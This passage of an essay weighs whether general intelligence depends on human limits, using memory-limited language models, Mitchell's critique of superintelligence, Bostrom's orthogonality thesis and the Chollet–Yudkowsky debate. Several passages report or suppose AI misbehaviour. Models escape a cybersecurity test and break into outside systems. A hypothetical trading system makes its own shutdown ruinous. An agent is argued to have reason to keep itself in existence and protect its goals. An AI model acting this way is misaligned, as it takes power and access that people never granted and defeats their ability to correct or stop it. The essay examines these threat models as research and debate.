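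The network failed when it trained on the full language from the start. Elman then limited its memory by erasing its record of earlier words after every third or fourth word. He lengthened this span in stages, to four or five words, then five or six, then six or seven, and finally stopped erasing the record. The sentences were as complex as before, but the network learned the language well. It did equally well with a full memory if it trained on simple sentences first.

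Elman explained both successes the same way. A network that can remember only three or four words can process only short sentences and fragments, so it starts by learning basic distinctions such as noun and verb, or singular and plural. These then guide its learning of longer sentences. A network that is given everything at once can learn a rule that works fairly often but misses the real structure.

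He also described a case in which starting small is disastrous. A network has to output "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. If training doesn't include the case with both switches on until late, the network typically learns to output "yes" whenever either switch is on, and can't correct this afterwards. Simple cases help only when the rules they suggest remain true later.

The psychologist Elissa Newport proposed in 1990 that children learn languages better than adults partly because they can process less at once, an idea known as "less is more". She had studied deaf adults who learned American Sign Language at different ages. Those who had learned it from birth did best on its grammar, then those who started early in childhood, then later learners. Newport suggested that young children notice the small parts of a sign because they can't remember the whole, while older learners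 memorise the whole and find it harder to recombine the parts.

However, age affects much besides memory, so these results don't show that a small memory caused the children's success. Elman's experiment seemed to fill this gap because he changed only the network's memory, but other researchers had trouble repeating the result.

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, trained 240 networks on languages similar to Elman's. Half began with simple sentences and half trained on complex ones throughout. The networks that trained on complex sentences throughout did better overall, and starting with simple sentences helped only in a contrived case. They concluded that such networks naturally learn short patterns before long ones, without being forced to. Beginning with simple sentences can teach a network patterns that it must later unlearn.

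That experiment varied the sentences rather than the memory. But *Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned?* (Poletiek, Conway and colleagues, 2018) reports that later simulations by Rohde and Plaut found no advantage for a reduced memory either, even with Elman's type of network and training sentences.

Poletiek and colleagues found the evidence from people equally mixed. In one study, adults who learned parts of a sign language while doing a distracting task used the signs more flexibly than adults who could concentrate. In another, making it harder for adults to remember things didn't help them learn an invented grammar. Most studies of how children pick up patterns without instruction find that children get better at it with age or stay the same, although "less is more" might suggest that younger children would do better.

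In their own experiments, Poletiek and colleagues did find that adults learned an invented grammar better by "starting small", with examples that began with simple structures and gradually became more complex. Putting the simplest structures first helped more than putting the shortest examples first. This is evidence that well-ordered lessons help, and a teacher could give such lessons to a learner with any size of memory.

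### A language model that forgets

Modern language models seem to count against Elman's conclusion, because they learn grammar well while keeping an exact record of every token in their context window, the text they can use at one time. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*, tested whether such models would learn better if they forgot.

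When a language model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much it draws on that token. Abishek Thamma and Micha Heilbron multiplied each weight by a retention value, B, that falls with distance:

B(d) = 1, if d < E

B(d) = 1 − [(d − E + 1) ÷ (n − E)]^(1/(eα)), if E ≤ d < n

- d is how many tokens back the model is looking, with 0 for the current token.
- E is the length of a buffer in which memory is perfect.
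- n is the length of the context window.
- α sets how strongly memory fades, and a larger value means more forgetting.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The following values assume a window of 256 tokens and an α of 2.

| Tokens back | Retention with no buffer | Retention with a buffer of 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 44% | 64% |
| 20 | 37% | 44% |
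| 100 | 16% | 17% |
| 255 | 0% | 0% |

Without a buffer, even the current token loses about a third of its weight. People remember the last few words they hear almost perfectly, and the buffer imitates this.

Thamma and Heilbron trained small models with 13.69 million parameters on two sets of text, much of it speech to children or suitable for them. One set had 10 million words, about what a child hears in the first two to five years, and the other had 100 million, about what a child hears by age 12. They trained each version ten times from different random starting points and measured its loss, the average penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability.

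| Words in training set | Type of memory | Change in loss compared with perfect memory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Fading at once | +0.0073 (worse) |
| 10 million | Fading after 5 tokens | −0.0059 (better) |
| 10 million | Fading after 10 tokens | −0.0135 (better) |
| 100 million | Fading after 10 tokens | −0.0207 (better) |

Models whose memory began fading immediately often misspelled words, presumably because the beginning of a word had faded before they reached the end. With a buffer, forgetting helped consistently but only slightly. At best, the models typically gave the correct token a probability about 2% higher, such as 10.2% instead of 10%. Grammar improved more clearly. When the models chose between a correct and an incorrect sentence, forgetting raised their accuracy by about 1 percentage point after the smaller training set and 2.3 points after the larger.

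This is better evidence for Newport's idea than the earlier simulations, because the paired models differed only in how good their memory was. But it is still limited. Thamma and Heilbron added the buffer after seeing that plain forgetting failed, though the later tests on grammar and the larger training set supported their choice. Unlike Elman's network, whose memory grew, their models had the same memory throughout training. Forgetting also made the models worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, so a more humanlike memory did not make them more humanlike in every respect.

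The most likely explanation is that words usually depend on other words nearby. A model that forgets has this fact built in, while a model with a perfect memory has to learn it from data. Thamma and Heilbron expect the advantage to shrink when models train on billions or trillions of tokens, because such models can easily learn this. The benefit of a fading memory may therefore depend on another human limit, the small amount of language a person hears.

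Models can learn a great deal from little data without human cognitive limits. Wilcox et al. (2025) describe a competition to train language models on 100 million words or fewer. The models learned reliable rules of language, though not yet in ways that plausibly resemble human learning. So a fading memory can help a learner, but it isn't essential for learning grammar.

### Machines with large memories

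If general intelligence requires human limits, removing those limits should eventually make a system less general. Some people expect this to happen with memory limits. *The benefits of cognitive limits* (Collins, 2015) quotes Gigerenzer's warning that people with too much memory would be worse at forming abstractions, drawing inferences and learning.

AI systems in 2026 are hard to reconcile with such a general rule. They have trained on far more text than anyone could read, can run programs that calculate very fast, and have proved theorems that specialists had worked on for decades. GPT-6 Astra also did much better on unfamiliar games when it kept more of its earlier reasoning.

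Evidence from people supports the same conclusion, since those who do well on memory tests also tend to do well on other mental tests. If a small memory were part of what makes intelligence general, one might expect the opposite. A memory much larger than any person's might still cause problems that this comparison can't reveal. But people have been extending their memories with writing for thousands of years, and it has helped them develop abstract subjects such as mathematics and law.

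A defender of Mitchell's view could reply that these machines have limits too. Astra can use only so much text at once, and each token takes time and money to produce. OpenAI had raised an earlier model's score on the games partly with a setting that replaced old material with a summary, so leaving out details may have helped. This reply is correct, but it supports only the much weaker claim that the machines have some limits, as every finite system does. Mitchell's argument depends on limits that resemble human ones, and a machine that can quote a long document word for word has a very different memory from ours.

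### Whether a thinking computer can add fast

Hofstadter was partly right. Much as he predicted, there is a barrier between a language model's answers and the hardware beneath them. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce a single token, but it can't use those operations directly to do a sum that someone gives it. It has to learn arithmetic, as a person does. Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't even describe correctly how it had added 36 and 59.

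However, a model can get around the barrier by writing a short program and reading its output as ordinary text. The model then doesn't have to follow every step of the calculation, which could otherwise confuse it.

One could object that this is like a person using a calculator. We don't say people can add a million numbers in a second just because they own a machine that can. If the calculator doesn't count as part of the thinker, Hofstadter was right about both people and language models. But someone who wants to know what an AI system can do should count the tools that come with it. With them, it can reason flexibly and calculate fast, even if different parts do the two jobs. Mitchell doubted that one machine could combine these abilities, and on this point she seems to have been wrong.

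### Emotions and social life

Success in mathematics and games is much weaker evidence about the role of emotions and biases in general intelligence. Mitchell's argument was mainly about social intelligence, and a system could prove theorems without knowing how to comfort a friend or settle an argument. She might call such a system an unusually accomplished but narrow savant.

Conversation is closer to what she had in mind. GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test shows that a machine doesn't need a human body or childhood to hold a convincing conversation. But a short chat requires much less than years of living among other people, keeping promises, repairing friendships and accepting the consequences of mistakes.

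Sutskever's story about the man who lost his emotions and then struggled to make decisions partly supports Mitchell. It suggests that people need emotions to decide what matters, but engineers might be able to give a machine a substitute. If the substitute affected the machine's attention and choices in all the ways that emotions affect ours, it would be debatable whether it was an emotion, and Mitchell would be right about what intelligence requires only if "emotion" were defined broadly enough to include it.

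Language models are also a poor test of whether a mind needs emotions and biases. They learn from human writing, which is full of both, and may have acquired at least some of the biases. A model's excellent social skills might therefore depend partly on traits it was supposed to lack. Researchers could test this by finding the internal features associated with a particular bias and suppressing them, as Anthropic's researchers did with the word "rabbit". If the model then gave worse advice about a quarrel between friends but did as well as before at mathematics, that would be the first direct evidence for Mitchell's view.

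## Whether superintelligence rests on a mistaken idea of generality

Mitchell's doubts about removing human limits were part of her wider criticism of the idea of superintelligence. She thinks people who predict superintelligence imagine that a machine could have intelligence in pure form and in any amount. If she is right, some arguments about superintelligence fail, but others don't depend on that assumption.

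### Two definitions

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes Good's condition, which many quotations omit, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

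Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that is far better than people "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition compares performance across domains, so it doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. An athlete who wins all ten events of a decathlon is the best competitor under any scoring table. Similarly, someone could check whether an intellect meets Bostrom's definition one domain at a time, but they would still have to decide which domains are "of interest" and how many exceptions "virtually all" allows.

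Bostrom also distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes from a reading group on his book. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at work that they can divide up. A quality superintelligence can do things that people can't do in practice, though it may be no faster or better at the things people can do. Bostrom thinks any of the three could eventually create the others, but they would start with different strengths.

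Bostrom also does not treat an IQ score as proof of broad ability. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog post about his book, he points out that a machine with an IQ of 6,455 might answer test questions with "superhuman efficiency but not much else".

### Where a single quantity comes in

Bostrom does use a single quantity when he discusses how quickly a machine might improve:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

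Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a system puts more effort into improving itself as it becomes more intelligent, and recalcitrance stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) shows that the growth becomes roughly linear if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence. The table illustrates both cases with invented numbers. Optimisation power is the system's intelligence plus 1 in both, while recalcitrance is 10 in the first and the system's intelligence plus 10 in the second.

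| Intelligence now | Yearly gain if recalcitrance is constant | Yearly gain if recalcitrance rises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 100.1 | 0.99 |

Recalcitrance might rise because a system makes the easy improvements first. According to *Superintelligence 6*, another set of notes from the reading group, Bostrom expects this with some ways of making people smarter, such as better diets. But he thinks recalcitrance will probably fall when AI reaches the human level, and that getting from there to superintelligence will likely take between minutes and years.

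Benthall also points out that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence. The choice of units matters because a change of scale can turn steady growth into explosive growth. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) gives an example from chess. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should win about 64% of the available points. Another scale, ExpElo, is the exponential of Elo and makes the same predictions. Here is how a program that gains 100 Elo points a year would look on both scales, with its first ExpElo rating set to 1.

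| Year | Elo | ExpElo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 2,100 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2,200 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 2,300 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 10 |

Chilson and Schwitzgebel say any claim of exponential growth requires that minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent. Such a claim also needs a reason to prefer one scale to another, because the program wins the same games whichever scale one uses.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, argues that Bostrom switches between three meanings of intelligence: the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. According to the essay, a machine would be skilled at designing AI under the first meaning, but its intelligence could grow exponentially only under the second. The essay adds that if intelligence is a mixture of separate abilities, there may be no single thing for the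 machine to increase.

A reader's comment on the essay makes the good point that the single quantity is "a red herring", because an AI could improve several abilities at once. Better programming could make experiments cheaper, and better experiments could suggest improvements to the programming, even if no single number summarised the two. Researchers could measure this feedback loop in ordinary units, such as the number of months it takes to halve the cost of training a model to a fixed standard. If AI did the work and each halving took less time than the last, that would be an explosion in the sense that matters, whether or not "intelligence" is a single quantity.

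The loop doesn't need a broadly capable machine either. Good's argument uses only one of the many activities in his definition, designing machines, and Benthall notes that an explosion requires only the abilities that help a system improve itself. A machine could therefore start an intelligence explosion without being superintelligent by Bostrom's definition.

### Mitchell's argument

Mitchell's 2019 essay is mainly a response to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had just published the book *Human Compatible*. Russell imagines a superintelligent climate-control system that is given the job of restoring carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and decides to do it by eliminating people. He warns that if we give a machine the wrong objective "and it is more intelligent than us, we lose". Mitchell's argument against this has four steps.

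1. Russell and Bostrom imagine a machine that combines human flexibility with a computer's speed and precision but lacks humanlike common sense.
2. The parts of general intelligence, including emotions, desires and a sense of self, can't easily be separated.
3. A generally intelligent machine's goals would therefore develop along with the rest of its intelligence, as it lived in human society and culture. Nobody could simply insert them.
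4. Its common sense, values and social judgement would restrain it in pursuing those goals, so it would not behave like Russell's climate machine.

The first step doesn't distinguish between a machine that doesn't know people object to extinction and one that knows but doesn't care. Ignorance would be hard to reconcile with the earlier definition by Bostrom that Mitchell quotes, which includes "general wisdom and social skills". But Russell's example doesn't depend on ignorance. A swindler has to understand very well what the victims want, and a climate machine could predict every objection to its plan and treat the objections as obstacles.

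The second step is plausible for people, though even among people, the able often lack good values. The comment on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* observes that someone can have a deep grasp of literature, great social skills and a talent for moral philosophy, and still want terrible things. For machines, some of the best evidence against the second step comes from Mitchell's own later work. If models are as jagged as she says, their abilities are much less tightly connected than ours. She could answer that this is why they lack general intelligence. But then a machine without general intelligence, in her sense, can prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove, and its lack of generality doesn't protect us from what else it might do.

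The third step has held up better. Any aims a language model has come from its training, not from a line of code, so they do develop together with its abilities. But Mitchell also writes that such a machine's objectives will not be easily "aligned", which is close to Russell's worry. If developers can't reliably choose a powerful machine's goals, they have more reason to be careful.

The fourth step requires the machine's values to be good, and growing up in human society doesn't guarantee this. Many people who did terrible things had plenty of common sense and were at home in their culture. Mitchell gives a reason to expect that a machine that learns from us will understand our values, and some reason to expect that it will share them, but these reasons aren't enough to rule out the machine Russell describes.

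### Whether intelligence brings good goals

Bostrom (2012) had already argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that a machine could be extremely intelligent and have a goal we would find absurd. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

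A chess program shows why the thesis is plausible. The program searches through possible moves and chooses those that lead to positions with high scores. If a programmer reverses the sign of the scores, the same search will look for ways to lose. The scores determine the goal, and the search works equally well in both cases.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues for a narrower version of the thesis, partly by pointing to AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. AIXI seeks whatever reward its environment provides, so it works equally well whether the reward is for curing diseases or making paperclips. No computer can run AIXI, but Armstrong argues that physically possible agents could also have arbitrary goals.

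The thesis works as a reply to Mitchell only under several conditions, the first being that intelligence has a narrow meaning. Bostrom uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He illustrates this with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his own pain in the usual way, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be brilliant at planning his life around the preference.

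*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom needs a much broader meaning of intelligence elsewhere. He says a superintelligence could gain six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. A machine with all of these would have most human abilities, presumably including the ability to think critically about its own goals. The essay calls it extraordinarily unlikely that such a machine would still want only paperclips.

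However, being able to question a goal doesn't give an agent a reason to abandon it. People usually reject an ambition because it conflicts with something else they care about, such as their families. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have nothing to weigh against them. The objection is stronger for a machine with many competing aims, which a model trained on human writing is more likely to have.

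The reply also depends on goals that last. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) notes that Bostrom relies on the possibility of final goals that are stable and strong enough to override everything else. He argues that an agent has a reason to protect its goal. An agent that wants to count sand, for example, will foresee that less counting will get done if it stops wanting to. He argues that almost any long-term goal also gives an agent a reason to stay in existence. But he allows for exceptions, since an agent might change its goals to make its promises believable, and a machine that never had a clear final goal would have nothing definite to protect.

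Finally, the thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom says it doesn't show how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal. The thesis refutes the claim that a highly capable planner must have good values, but it doesn't establish how likely a real one is to have bad values, which depends on how developers train it.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on an intelligence explosion

François Chollet criticized Good's idea in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, two years before he proposed his measure of intelligence. He argued that intelligence belongs to a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, so improving the brain alone will achieve little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about self-improving AI since the 1990s, responded to almost every passage of the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence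 explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

| Chollet's argument | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|
| A human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to control it. | People could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to drive cars. |
| Children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. | Children have always had people around them, so evolution had no reason to produce brains that could do without them. Engineers may be able to. |
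| People with very high IQs don't take over the world. | Human brains are all very similar. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that didn't stop people from reaching the Moon. |
| Hard problems are solved by civilisation as a whole, and no individual could build a mind greater than its own. | The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed everything people knew about Go after playing itself for three days. |
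| Systems that improve themselves run into bottlenecks, so their progress is roughly linear. | The world economy has kept growing exponentially because people find ways around bottlenecks. |

Chollet also used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky replied by comparing methods of predicting a series of coin tosses. One method always gives heads a 73% chance. It works perfectly for a coin with that bias and badly for most others. A second, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from the tosses so far:

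probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 151 ÷ 227, or about 67%. After some tosses of the 73% coin, it predicts nearly as well as the first method, and it also works on coins with any other bias. But if the tosses repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, the rule settles at about a one-in-three chance of heads on every toss, while a person soon can predict the next one. An ideal method that considered every possible computer program, and favoured the shorter ones, would find patterns that people miss.

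Each method in this series succeeds in a wider range of realistic cases than the one before it, so generality can increase even though no method is best everywhere. Yudkowsky needs only this modest sense of "general" to say that people are more general than octopuses, and that a machine could be more general than people. The example doesn't put minds on a numerical scale or show how hard the next step would be.

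Yudkowsky is also more convincing about IQ. Differences among people are a poor guide to what a very different kind of mind could do, as AlphaGo Zero demonstrated in one field. But Go was an unusually favourable case, because its rules are exact and the program could generate all the experience it needed by playing millions of games against itself. Mathematics has a similar advantage when software can check proofs. To learn whether a drug is safe, however, a machine has to wait for results from tests on living subjects.

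Benthall argues that a system can improve at any kind of prediction by calculating more accurately or more quickly, but that beyond a certain point it needs better data, which it can't get just by rewriting itself. Yudkowsky answers arguments of this kind by saying that a system may need some experience without needing a lot, and that three days might be enough where a person takes thirty years. Which of them is right will vary from one field to another, so the need for data is a reason to expect uneven progress, but it doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

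The dispute about linear and exponential growth matters less than either man suggests. An economy that becomes 2% more productive each year is growing exponentially, but its productivity takes 35 years to double, which is too slow to call an explosion. The more important question is whether AI would make the loop run much faster. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, but had only ordinary computers to experiment on, progress might speed up by a factor of 50. His guess already allows for serious bottlenecks, and it would still mean 50 years of research in one year.

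*Superintelligence 6* discusses what Bostrom calls "crossover", the point at which most of a system's further improvement comes from its own work. Ordinary tools are a long way from it. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, staff who spent 0.5% of their working time searching would save only 0.05% of that time. AI agents contribute far more than that to AI research, and OpenAI estimates that its agents now complete nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. But a success rate on short tasks doesn't show how much of the overall improvement came from the agents, and in Epoch AI's test the best models couldn't match a recent human training method. Chollet's claim that better brains won't change the pace of progress now looks doubtful, though the evidence doesn't show that crossover has happened.

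### Power instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this debate is about the wrong property and that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Knowledge, tools and institutions have given people much more power than they had thousands of years ago, though their brains have hardly changed. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a system can be very capable without having much power, and that society should concentrate on limiting the power it gives to AI systems.

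*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technology. Bostrom attributes human power to slightly better mental faculties, which let people pass on their culture. In *Superintelligence 8 cognitive superpowers*, a discussion of his chapter on the six superpowers, a commenter asks whether the key was general intelligence or only better ways of storing and sharing information.

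The distinction is useful, but some abilities let a system gain power that nobody has agreed to give it. A system that is good at hacking can obtain access, and one that is good at persuasion can get people to act for it. In a small example from July 2026, models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into outside systems that the testers had not given them access to. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this calls for better security, which is the sort of measure they recommend. But how much security is enough depends on how capable the system is, so capability still matters.

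### What remains without general intelligence

Someone can reject the idea of general intelligence and still expect very capable machines. LeCun and his co-authors reject it in their paper on Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, yet they want to build machines that can learn to outperform people at anything people do. Such machines would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence if they learned enough skills.

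Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a machine will ever surpass people at virtually everything, because they expect its strengths and weaknesses to keep differing from ours. They think what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls "hyperintelligence" is much more likely. The term covers superintelligence but also "savant systems", which are far better than people at some things and worse at others. Schneider warns that if we wait for a machine that resembles us before preparing for superintelligence, we may be caught off guard.

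A savant system could matter a great deal. One that was superhuman at research, persuasion and hacking could break into a hospital's computers even if critics could show that it miscounted the objects in a photograph and got lost in simple stories. A comment on *Superintelligence 6* describes an even narrower case, a trading system that arranges its investments so that shutting it down would ruin many powerful institutions. Such a system would need great skill in finance and some ability to anticipate its opponents, but little else.

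Weaknesses would still limit such a system. A long plan can fail because the system does one step badly, and opponents who discovered a weakness could exploit it. The system might get around a weakness by using other software or paying people to help. So the danger depends on whether its weaknesses affect what it is trying to do, which can't be determined by counting its silly mistakes.

### Two forecasts

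In 2019, Mitchell wrote that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries", and that the best machines were far below people in all but fairly narrow domains. Seven years later, machines had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, learned new games in fewer moves than most people, and passed for human in conversation, so her description is out of date. If general intelligence means breadth and depth, as Chen and colleagues use the term, her forecast was also badly wrong.

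Mitchell meant something more demanding, a mind in which common sense, values and social judgement are integrated. Success at proofs and games doesn't show that a machine has such a mind, what it would want if it had more power, how reliably it would apply what it knows, or whether it could surpass people in virtually every domain. Rapid progress is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that machines with these capabilities are centuries away, but it isn't evidence that they already exist.

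Good was wrong in the opposite direction, expecting an ultraintelligent machine too soon. *I. J. Good*, from Boys Who Cried AI, quotes his 1965 prediction that it was "more probable than not" that one would arrive within the twentieth century. Yet he also expected the first one to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", which describes today's leading systems well. A wrong date doesn't refute the reasoning behind a forecast, so Mitchell's argument about goals should also be judged separately from any error about timing.

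### Which arguments depend on generality

These arguments need a single scale of intelligence:

- Machine intelligence will grow exponentially. This also needs a reason to prefer one unit of measurement to another.
- AI will climb from below the human level to that level and then far beyond it, passing everyone at a definite point.
- Whichever side is more intelligent will win. Taken literally, Russell's warning has this form, though he could restate it in terms of particular abilities.

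These need breadth, but no single scale:

- A machine could be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition.
- A superintelligence would have all six of Bostrom's superpowers.
- Machines could replace people in nearly every kind of intellectual work.
- A generally intelligent machine would have enough common sense and social judgement to restrain it, as Mitchell believes.

These need neither:

- AI that is good at AI research could speed up its own improvement.
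- A skilled planner could have almost any goal. Bostrom's wording mentions levels of intelligence, but the point holds for any particular planning skill, as the chess program shows.
- An agent with a long-term goal usually has a reason to stay in existence and protect that goal.
- A system that is superhuman in a few fields, such as hacking and persuasion, could do great harm while failing at simple tasks.
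- Society should limit the power it gives to AI systems, however intelligent they are.
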